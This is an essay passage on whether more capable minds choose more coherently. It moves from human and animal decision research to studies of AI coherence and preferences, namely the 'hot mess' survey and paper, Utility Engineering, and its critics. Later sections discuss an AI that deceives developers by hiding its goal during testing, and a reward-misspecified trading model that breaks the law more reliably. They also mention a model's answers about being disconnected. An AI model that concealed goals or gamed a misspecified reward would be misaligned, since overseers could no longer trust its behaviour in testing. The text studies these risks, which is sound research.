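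If Cosmides is right, her experiments are good evidence for Omohundro's premise. People reason well about a kind of problem that must have come up constantly, and poorly when the same logic appears in an unfamiliar setting. She and Omohundro differ mainly over whether to call this poor performance irrational. Her side judges a mind by how well it solves the problems that shaped it. This standard is close to what Gigerenzer calls *ecological rationality*, which a rule has if it works well in the surroundings where its user normally applies it.

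### When the experimenter has the wrong answer

Some supposed errors are errors only by a standard that other people reject. Many subjects turn over E and 4 in Wason's puzzle, which is a mistake in logic. Pothos and Pleskac describe an analysis by Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater in which this choice makes sense because the subjects are trying to reduce their uncertainty about the rule.

The "hot hand" in basketball is a better example. Players and fans believe that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, but a famous 1985 study found no sign of it in the records. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues accept that finding and explain the belief as a habit suited to a world where food comes in clumps, so an animal that has just found a berry will probably find more nearby.

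But in 2018 Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the statistics. Toss a fair coin three times, and work out what fraction of the heads were followed by another head. (Ignore the last toss, which nothing follows.) Six of the eight possible sequences have a head in the first two tosses:

| Sequence | Share of heads followed by a head |
|---|---|
| HHH | 1 |
| HHT | 1/2 |
| HTH | 0 |
| HTT | 0 |
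| THH | 1 |
| THT | 0 |

The average is 5/12, or about 42%, even though each flip is independent. So a player whose record shows 50% after a hit is doing better than chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, they found evidence of streaks in the original data. Psychologists had used the fans as a standard example of irrationality for thirty years, but the fans seem to have been at least partly right.

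Explaining away every result like this would be a mistake. The psychologist Keith Stanovich complains that a determined defender of human reason can always find an excuse, such as a lapse of attention or a misread question. He quotes Kahneman's joke that such people recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". In his commentary in *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, by Chater, Felin and colleagues (2017), he gives two reasons to think many of the errors are real.

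One sign that people's choices are irrational is that they tend to agree they made a mistake. Subjects who have just given different answers to two wordings of the same problem often say afterwards that the wording shouldn't have affected them. This is a good test because it judges people by their own standard. The evidence is less clear for Independence, since MacCrimmon's executives mostly stuck to their Allais-style choices. In 2022, Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found stronger evidence that people see such choices as mistakes. They asked people which axioms they wanted to follow and showed them where their choices had conflicted with those axioms, and many revised the choices.

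Stanovich's other reason is that people with higher cognitive ability are often more likely to give the answer textbooks recommend, even when an evolutionary psychologist would call the more popular answer adaptive. If the popular answer served people best, it would be odd for more able people to give it less often.

He also distinguishes benign from hostile surroundings, which helps Omohundro's argument. Surroundings are benign when the cues people rely on are useful and nobody is tampering with them. They become hostile when someone works out which cues people respond to and arranges them for profit, as supermarkets do with their shelves. A habit that has been harmless for a very long time can therefore become harmful within a few years. However, Pothos and Pleskac mention a review that found little evidence that people's actual incoherence harms them.

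### Whether simpler animals are more consistent

Stanovich thinks that other animals largely conform to the axioms of rationality, and that humans break them more often because human minds are more complex. We would expect the opposite if incoherence came from lack of brainpower. *Why humans are sometimes less rational than animals*, an online post about his 2013 paper, reproduces the abstract, which lists three causes of the human violations.

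He calls the first *contextual complexity*. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two, but takes nothing when only one is left, because it is rude to take the last. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on whether the bowl holds another apple. A pigeon would eat the apple either way, so its choices would look more consistent than hers.

*Symbolic complexity* means caring about what an act stands for. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. People often refuse a small share because it is unfair. Keith Jensen and colleagues devised a version for chimpanzees, who accepted almost any offer above zero.

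The third cause is what Stanovich calls the *strong evaluator struggle*, which arises when people judge their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't, so he may buy a packet in the evening and throw it away in the morning. An animal that never judges its desires has no such conflict. One reader of the post summarized its argument as humans breaking the axioms partly because they are rational.

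These examples are weaker evidence of incoherence than they look. If we describe the guest's options as "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two", her preferences are consistent. A player who values fairness can turn down a dollar without violating any axiom, since the axioms don't require anyone to be selfish. Only the smoker clearly works against himself. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* also counts against the idea that weighing several values at once makes people inconsistent. Subjects in that study judged 21 moral dilemmas, and their intuitive judgments were coherent, even though simulations showed that a person could contradict himself up to 152 times.

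The other half of Stanovich's claim, that animals are consistent, has mixed support. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) gave male fruit flies a choice among females from several inbred lines. The males' preferences formed a single consistent ranking, and following it brought them more offspring.

But the roundworm *C. elegans*, a far simpler animal with 302 neurons, fails a similar test. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports an experiment in which worms could crawl towards one of three options. When the third was a neutral liquid, they preferred the first odour to the second by about two to one. When the third was another odour, which attracted only about 10% of the worms, the rest preferred the second to the first by about two to one. This inconsistency arises in single sensory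 neurons, where one odour changes the response to another, so it certainly does not come from sophisticated thinking.

Primates do no better. Pothos and Pleskac describe capuchin monkeys that could trade tokens with either of two experimenters. One offered a small amount of food and sometimes added to it, while the other offered more and sometimes took some away. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who added food, which resembles the way people react to gains and losses. Slime moulds, which have no neurons, also change their preferences when a poorer option appears.

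In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão reviews this literature and concludes that humans are neither exceptionally rational nor exceptionally irrational. That seems right, but a narrower version of Stanovich's point is still important. A new ability creates new opportunities for inconsistency as well as ways to correct old ones. Someone who can do algebra may notice that two descriptions of a gamble are equivalent, while being able to imagine how a choice will look to the neighbours adds another consideration to reconcile with the rest. Stanovich's own results show that coherence rises with ability among people on certain tests, but he argues that it falls as ability rises across species. So we can't assume that a more intelligent mind will be more coherent without looking at what its extra intelligence consists of.

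### A forager that eats best by choosing in circles

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, consider two explanations for animals' apparently bad decisions: a rule that works well where it evolved may fail in a laboratory, or the biologist may have misjudged which decision is best. For example, a small bird that needs ten seeds to survive the night should gamble on an even chance of sixteen or none rather than accept a certain eight, but an observer who assumed that it wanted to avoid risk would think the gamble foolish.

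McNamara, Houston and Pete Trimmer later showed that the second explanation can account even for circular preferences. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, it can be best for an animal to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their model assumes only that the options available now are a guide to what will be available shortly, and that some options take longer to deal with than others. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works.

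| Food | Energy | Time to eat | How long it stays if left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 units | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| B | 6 units | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| C | 5 units | 4 minutes | 1 minute |

Whenever the animal isn't eating one of these foods, it picks up scattered seeds that give it half a unit of energy a minute. Suppose it wants as much energy as possible.

- **A or B.** If it eats A first, B is still there, so it gets 3 + 6 = 9 units in six minutes. If it starts with B, A has gone by the time it finishes, and it gets 6 units plus 1 from seeds. It should choose A.
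- **B or C.** Whichever it leaves will disappear before it has finished the other. B gives 6 units in four minutes and C gives 5, so it should choose B.
- **A or C.** If it eats A, C has gone, and it gets 3 units plus 1 from seeds in four minutes. C gives 5 units in the same time, so it should choose C.

The animal's choices are circular, yet it never wastes anything. A rival with a fixed ranking of the foods would choose wrongly in at least one of these pairs. The same approach can explain why an irrelevant option sometimes affects a choice. If a much better food has just vanished and may soon come back, it makes sense to eat something quick in the meantime.

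The axioms still hold in a sense. Fawcett and colleagues point out that they apply to one-off choices, whereas the real choice here is between whole rules for foraging. By that measure the animal is consistent, because it always follows the rule that brings in the most energy. This defence redescribes the choice, as some defences of Allais's choices redescribe the outcomes, but it is easier to justify here because researchers can measure how long the food stays, so the theorist can't invent whatever excuse fits.

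In a laboratory, an experimenter offers the animal A or B and immediately removes the one it doesn't take. If the animal follows its old rule, it chooses A and gets 4 units in four minutes, including the seeds, when it could have had 6. Omohundro's premise covers this loss, because evolution never exposed the animal to experimenters. But selection favoured the rule itself because it worked, so the rule is not an oversight.

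Real animals show habits that may have a similar origin. Fawcett and colleagues describe birds, insects and fish that learned about one food source while hungry and another while well fed. The animals later preferred the first, even when it was no better and sometimes when it was worse. Where conditions shift slowly between plenty and scarcity, an animal that can't observe them directly can use its own hunger as a clue. Mistakes are most dangerous in hard times, so the animal benefits from giving more weight to whatever worked then.

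Other apparent violations of rationality disappear when experimenters look more closely. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, found that adding a poor option changed how starlings chose between two better ones, which seemed irrational. But the effect depended on whether the extra option had left the birds hungrier. Preferences that change with hunger aren't contradictory, so the starlings weren't being irrational.

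### Fitness and what an animal wants

Omohundro calls a mind irrational when it wastes resources by its own standards. Evolution selects by a different standard, fitness, which is roughly how many copies of an animal's genes reach later generations. Zilhão distinguishes the two standards with terms from the biologist Alex Kacelnik. An animal is *economically rational* if its choices are consistent, and *biologically rational* if they maximise its fitness. A couple who use contraception all their lives may have consistent preferences but leave no descendants. The circular forager maximises its fitness, but its choices between pairs of foods, taken alone, are inconsistent.

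The two standards can conflict even in situations that occur all the time. Imagine a species that nests either in a valley or on a hill. In three years out of four only the valley nests survive, and in the fourth only the hill nests do. A bird that wants its own chicks to live should always choose the valley, which gives them a 75% chance. But a family line in which every bird did so would die out in the first bad year. If a fraction $f$ of the line nests in the valley, its long-run growth is proportional to

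$$f^{3/4}(1-f)^{1/4},$$

which is largest when $f$ is 3/4. Selection therefore favours birds that choose the valley at random three quarters of the time. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* develops this idea in general terms, and notes that behaviour may be irrational for an individual but not for the population.

People often do something similar when they try to guess which of two lights will come on next. If the left one comes on 75% of the time, many people guess left about 75% of the time. They are then right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but they could be right 75% of the time by always guessing left. Stanovich cites a study in which people who guessed this way rated the other strategy as better once somebody described it to them. It isn't certain that they inherited the habit from ancestors who had to spread their bets. If they did, evolution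 gave them a habit that is bad by their own standards, and did so in circumstances their ancestors met constantly.

This is a problem for Omohundro's view that people are quite rational in situations that arose often in their past. Frequent exposure to a situation removes behaviour that reduces fitness, but it can leave alone, or even encourage, behaviour that deprives an animal of something it wants. This strengthens his comparison with machines in one way, because humans may have flaws he didn't count. But it also weakens the inference that behaviour is rational because natural selection has tested it, which was half of his explanation.

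Some flaws last because they do too little harm for selection to remove them, or because the way brains work makes them hard to avoid. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* gives a possible example. The study found that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. When a monkey named Ada was full, she chose inconsistently among foods such as apple, sweet potato and white bread, preferring one food to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A full monkey loses very little by picking the wrong food, so selection may not have removed this inconsistency.

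So violations of the axioms can have several causes, and how much a machine would gain by avoiding them depends on the cause. As Omohundro said, a machine could anticipate the shiny bumper and avoid the bird's mistake. It would gain almost nothing by correcting Ada's choice of snacks. If it had to gather food under the same conditions as the forager, it should make the same circular choices.

Biologists can easily invent a use for any odd habit after the fact, so they need a way to test which explanation is right. Fawcett and colleagues suggest comparing species. A bias that is useful where conditions fluctuate should be stronger in animals that live on scattered, short-lived food such as fruit and nectar than in animals that graze on grass. The data are patchy. Honeybees, starlings and various mammals react to a reward differently if they have recently had a better or worse one, while goldfish,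 toads and pigeons apparently don't. The difference may reflect how each species finds its food, or just the nervous system it inherited.

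## Whether more capable systems act more consistently

If Krueger's convergent rationality thesis is right, machines should become more consistent as they become more capable. Two studies have looked for this trend in existing systems, one by collecting people's opinions and the other by running AI models on the same tasks many times. Both found some signs of the opposite, but neither tested the kind of consistency described by the axioms.

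### Sixty entities in two rankings

In his 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the fear that a superintelligent machine would take over the world in single-minded pursuit of one goal. He thought this fear rested on the untested assumption that a very intelligent machine would also be very coherent. Humans are the cleverest animals, yet they seemed to him a "hot mess" of shifting goals and self-sabotage. This is close to Stanovich's view that humans break the axioms more often than other animals do.

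To test the assumption, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 entities, which included well-known AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and organisations such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of these 11 had also drawn up a list. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the entities for each person and didn't tell them what he expected to find.

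He told the first group to judge each entity's capability and ignore how effectively the entity used it. He asked the second group about coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals, and to what degree the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

He then averaged each group's rankings and plotted one against the other. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The correlation looked strong for creatures and AI models, and weaker for organisations. The raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures ranked equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein thought evolution might explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals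 use it to survive and breed.

He concluded that building very intelligent machines was unlikely to lead to superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal, and more likely to lead to something like industrial accidents. He found some comfort in this, because an incoherent machine's faults should be obvious at every stage of its development.

### What the raters were judging

The rankings came from eleven acquaintances with similar training, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed so much about coherence that he suspected they had understood the question differently. The trend was still larger than the error bars.

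His three wordings make such a misunderstanding likely. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post about the later study, pointed out that the first two wordings favour anything with a simple goal, so that a thermostat does well on them and Google badly. The third concerns whether an entity's parts work against each other, as they do in someone who keeps making the same resolution and breaking it. A woman with a job, three children and a garden may have complicated but compatible goals, and she would still look less like the maximiser of one fixed function than a sea anemone does.

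Sohl-Dickstein raised the related worry that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but that we understand less of what crows do because they are cleverer.

The way people choose examples could also create the pattern. Suppose clever organisations are neither more nor less coherent than others, but an organisation becomes well known only if it is clever, coherent or both. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the well-known clever organisations will be coherent, and so will all of the well-known organisations that aren't clever. Anybody who ranks only well-known organisations will then find the clever ones less coherent. The same could happen with well-known people, but it wouldn't explain the rankings of animals.

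Even if the raters were right, the more intelligent entities could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If one system has a capability of 10 and applies 80% of it coherently, its effective capability is 8. If another has a capability of 100 and applies only 30% coherently, its effective capability is 30. Developers train and sell models to get things done, so they have a reason to raise effective capability whether or not coherence falls as total capability rises.

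He also allowed that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent entities examined their own behaviour and made themselves more coherent, as Omohundro expected. Sohl-Dickstein thought we should treat it as a warning if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together.

### Splitting errors in two

Sohl-Dickstein wanted to replace the opinions with measurements. For AI models, he suggested checking how much their performance varied with random chance and with small changes to the task. He later worked on a study that did something like this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same tasks at least 30 times each, and worked out how much of the error came from a constant mistake and how much from variation between runs:

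$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The index $i$ ranges over the questions. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option, and 1 for a model whose answers scatter but whose average answer is right.

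The coding tasks show how the measure behaves. A model writes a program, and the program passes or fails each of a set of automatic checks. If it passes a particular check in a fraction $p$ of the runs, the error on that check is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. The error-incoherence for that check is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p}=p.$$

On a single check, a model's error-incoherence equals its pass rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9 and one that passes one time in ten scores 0.1. The better model always scores higher, unless it never fails. Over many checks, the score is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to the checks the model fails more often. A better model can therefore score lower if the checks it still fails are ones it fails every time.

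The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models of different sizes with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. These models date from mid-2025, so the results are only indirect evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

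### Longer reasoning and more scattered mistakes

All these models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. When the team sorted questions by the average length of this reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length for every model and every type of task. In the coding tasks it rose with the number of actions. In a later blog post, Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. In one case, which they picked because the answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection almost every time they asked.

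The data could have come out the other way, though one reader objected that the result was trivially true because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. A model could get a hard question wrong in the same way every time, and then its error would be all bias. On a single check in the coding tasks, more failures mean a lower score.

It is less clear that long reasoning causes the scatter. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the team also compared runs on the same question, splitting them into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one.

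*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation of this comparison. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument can support several. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of how the questions are built, regardless of the model.

Another of the team's results is evidence that longer reasoning alone does not raise error-incoherence. When the team turned up the developers' setting for how long a model reasons, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The team guesses that a larger allowance gives a model more chance to correct itself. An unusually long run on a particular question, by contrast, may be a symptom of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

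Averaging worked better. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Averaging works well for quiz questions, but it can't help after an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting the wrong database.

### Larger models

The forecast about machines depends more on what happens as models get larger and better, and the results on that were mixed. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. The larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was also lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, a trend the team describes as noisy.

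Both kinds of error shrink as the models grow, but at different rates. Suppose squared bias falls in proportion to $N^{-a}$ and variance in proportion to $N^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The ratio of variance to squared bias is then proportional to $N^{a-b}$. If $a$ were 0.5 and $b$ were 0.3, a model ten times larger would have about a third of the squared bias and half of the variance. Its error-incoherence would be higher even though both kinds of error were smaller. In the Qwen3 data, squared bias fell at a similar rate for every group of questions, while variance fell much more slowly for the hard ones.

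Two other families, Gemma3 and Llama3, showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, except for Llama3 on MMLU. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma3's five groups of questions. He thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise, and by his count, larger models did no worse than smaller ones in most of the experiments. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that the count depends on how much weight each experiment gets, because two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise. But one of those two was the 2023 survey, which arguably measured only opinion.

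The other was a toy experiment. The team wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface by taking small steps downhill, and trained small language models, with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters, to imitate it. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

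RobertM thinks we can learn almost nothing about dangerous machines from this, because the smaller models lost the path and got stuck rather than aiming at some other point on the surface, so their bias came from lack of ability. One of his readers answered that if bias falls first, that is at least some evidence that models learn what to aim for before they become good at reaching it. That seems fair, but the evidence is weak because the models always chose the most likely next digit, so the variance here came from different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it came from repeated runs.

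*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up on whole agents, though it is not a replication. It reports that smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models that don't reason first, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. However, the most capable model from each company was the best at following the rules it was given.

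### A larger share of a smaller error

The most important objection to Hägele and colleagues' measure is that it is a ratio. Here are two imaginary systems:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The second system has three times the error-incoherence of the first, but it is better at reliably getting a particular result. It makes far fewer constant mistakes and fewer scattered ones. Its remaining errors are also easier to remove, because averaging three of its answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and halve the total error.

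RobertM illustrated this with a system that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, and he asked why this should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. A broken machine that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, so it is perfectly coherent by this measure. Another commenter added that skilled behavior sometimes varies. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, is to choose at random, which produces different results from one game to the next.

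One of the paper's authors replied that RobertM's system would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would tend to differ from one run to the next. The author also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but don't much care how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. A ratio is a reasonable way to answer that reasonable question, but judging whether machines are becoming more consistent also requires the absolute amounts. In these experiments, both kinds of error generally fell as models grew.

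One author also conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what the paper measured, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent machines. The authors revised both the paper and the blog post. According to the abstract on the conference's website, models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised abstract makes this claim about their failures instead. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

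The two sides also disagreed about machines that deceive their developers. RobertM complained that the paper ruled these out by assumption. A machine that hid its real goal would look friendly during testing, and its few visible mistakes might well be scattered. The author answered that such a machine would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something other than what we want. But tests would reveal that bias only if they included a situation in which the machine was prepared to act.

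Hägele and colleagues have a more general reason to expect scattered failures. A language model produces its output step by step, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all the systems that work this way steadily pursue one goal. RobertM quoted an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, that only a vanishingly small fraction write grammatical English either, yet training produces those without trouble. The author agreed and said the point was that developers have to work for every such property. On that reading, the argument gives no reason to think that steady pursuit of a goal will be harder to train than other properties, and companies want systems that can finish long tasks.

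The paper also gives a reason to expect some errors to become *more* consistent. A model can be biased because it falls short of what its training rewarded, or because the training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues think the second problem hardly arose in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that when developers choose the reward badly, the resulting bias will come to dominate, because the model's other errors shrink as it improves and this one doesn't. For example, a trading program rewarded only for profit might break the law more reliably as it got better.

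### Circular preferences and forgotten goals

Neither study measured coherence as the axioms define it. A model with circular preferences could make the same choices in all 30 runs. Another model might have a perfectly consistent ranking but vary between runs because it occasionally misreads the question. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare a model's choices across different questions, as they do when they test models' preferences directly.

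The studies didn't measure how steadily a system keeps to a goal during a long task either. Error-incoherence depends on the outcomes of separate runs. Suppose an agent adopted a goal at random at the start of each run and then pursued it as relentlessly as Omohundro's chess robot. Thirty runs could have thirty different outcomes and a very high error-incoherence, even though the agent acted consistently within each run. One commenter thought such an agent would be unstable, because if it could lose yesterday's goal, it could probably lose today's. That may be true of an agent that has to remember its goal from day to day, but it is less convincing if the goal depends on some detail of the first instruction, which the agent can reread at any time.

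*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes three ways an agent can go wrong within a run. The agent may read an important warning early on and lose track of it after thousands of words of other work. It may never look for information it could easily have found. Or it may take everything relevant into account and do the harmful thing anyway. All three could raise error-incoherence, but only the last suggests that something is wrong with the agent's values.

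The post predicts that lost information explains most of the scatter in long runs, and proposes a test that has not yet been carried out. Researchers would take the runs that failed and repeat the warning just before the harmful decision. If the agent then behaves well, it had a suitable goal all along but had lost track of it. Better memory would make such agents behave more consistently without changing their preferences.

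## How language models score on tests of rational choice

A single answer can't show that a language model's preferences are circular, so researchers have to compare its choices across many questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Utility Engineering* and found that the choices of more capable models came closer to fitting a single utility function, as we would expect from the convergent rationality thesis. Other researchers have since found more inconsistency in similar data.

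### Kayaks, horses and world poverty

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which the model would prefer, and let it answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options because some models tend to favour one letter. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results apply to systems from 2024.

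The team then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. A model might pick a horse over a kayak only seven times in ten, so one fixed number for each outcome would be too rigid. Instead, they treated the utility of each outcome $x$ as varying at random around an average $m_x$, with variance $v_x$. The gap between two outcomes is then

$$g=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}$$

and the chance that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $g$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84%, and a gap of 2 gives 98%.

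Suppose, for illustration, that every variance is 1/2, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. A model picks the horse over the kayak 69% of the time, a gap of 0.5 between their averages, and the fall in poverty over the horse 93% of the time, a gap of 1.5. If we set the kayak's average at 0, the horse's is 0.5 and the fall in poverty's is 2. The formula then gives a 98% chance that the model will pick the fall in poverty over the kayak. If the model does so at that rate, three numbers summarise all its choices. If it instead picks the kayak half the time, no averages or variances can fit all three results, because the kayak and the fall in poverty would need the same average, but the horse's average would have to be above the kayak's and below the fall in poverty's.

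Mazeika and colleagues fitted the formula to some of each model's answers and used it to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. For a random set of three outcomes, the largest models' answers had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin toss.

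This result is striking, but most random sets of three outcomes are easy to rank. Ranking a fall in poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike, doesn't require a subtle utility function. Tversky used gambles that differed only slightly when he wanted circular choices from his Harvard students. Even a low rate of cycles also leaves many for someone to exploit. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three outcomes from 500, so at a rate of half a percent, one round of answers to every pair would contain about 100,000 cycles.

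To measure completeness, Mazeika and colleagues checked how decisively each model chose, and larger models were more decisive. But an agent that is exactly indifferent between two options also satisfies the axiom. A bigger problem is that a model allowed to reply only "A" or "B" can't express a preferential gap, like the one between the egg and the album. On close questions, GPT-4o often picked "A" regardless of which outcome carried that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference, which made the utility functions fit better, but a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes might answer the same way. Thornley's test would distinguish the two cases by adding a dollar to one option and checking whether the model then consistently prefers it.

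The team also offered gambles, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its prizes. The axioms don't require this, because they guarantee only that *some* utility function averages correctly, not necessarily the one we infer from how often a model picks each prize. So the trend is somewhat better evidence for the ideal than satisfying the axioms alone would be.

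Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers to open questions as well as choices between "A" and "B", though many answers still don't match them.

### Whether the ranking survives a change of question

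Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typos, with different option labels, and after long extracts from software projects. The rankings produced by GPT-4o and a smaller version of it hardly changed.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found much less stability. They asked five models, including GPT-4o, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Sometimes they reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its words. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. When the researchers asked for reasons before the rating, the ratings shifted significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

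Both results could be right. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay much the same while closely ranked pairs swap places, and many survey questions ask about options that are nearly tied. Khan and colleagues do rule out inferring small differences in values from only one way of asking.

Khan and colleagues' most damaging experiment concerned the best-known finding in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it again seemed to favour some countries.

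We might reply that GPT-4o had merely learned the respectable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if someone asked outright. A system that decides where to send the only ambulance can't answer "No preference" either. But a slight lean in forced choices is weak evidence for a ratio of ten to one. The ratio comes from a curve that the team fitted for each country,

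$$U(N)=a\ln N+b,$$

where $N$ is the number of lives. If $a$ is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth $e^{(b_J-b_{US})/a}$ American lives. Suppose the model picks one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time, which is a gap of 0.46 on the scale used above. If $a$ is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.6 to one. If $a$ is 0.2, it is ten to one, but such a model would also pick ten lives over one in the *same* country only 68% of the time. An alarming exchange rate can therefore arise because a model pays little attention to numbers.

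I think Khan and colleagues defeat the claim that GPT-4o has a settled view about how much foreigners' lives are worth, but only limit the claim that one ranking predicts most of its forced choices. They say their work doesn't make such tests invalid in general. They also tested only one model on the question about lives, and averaged its ratings instead of fitting curves.

### One ranking or several

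*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the single utility function more directly. A model that has one ranking but whose answers vary because of random noise should satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model can violate this condition without having circular preferences, for instance by picking A over C only 60% of the time.

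The paper reports significant violations in every combination of model and dataset it covers, and concludes that no single ranking with the same random noise throughout could have produced them. Several rankings predict the choices better than one. A model's choices might depend mainly on the number of lives in some dilemmas and on the victims' ages in others, much as the car buyer in the first section compared some cars on speed and others on safety.

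The result doesn't quite refute the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because their formula lets some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose A, B and C have averages of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The formula gives a 92% chance of preferring A to B, 63% for B to C, and only 74% for A to C. So even a single ranking can violate the condition. The paper is strongest against the simpler view that there is a firm ranking, with random errors that affect all comparisons equally.

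Newer models are still only partly consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports how five models chose between moral principles in twelve sets of short stories, which varied in how serious the stakes were and which option came first. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 out of 12. When the test also required a model to follow its ranking at least nine times in ten, only 8 of the 60 sets passed, and 6 of those were GPT-5.2's.

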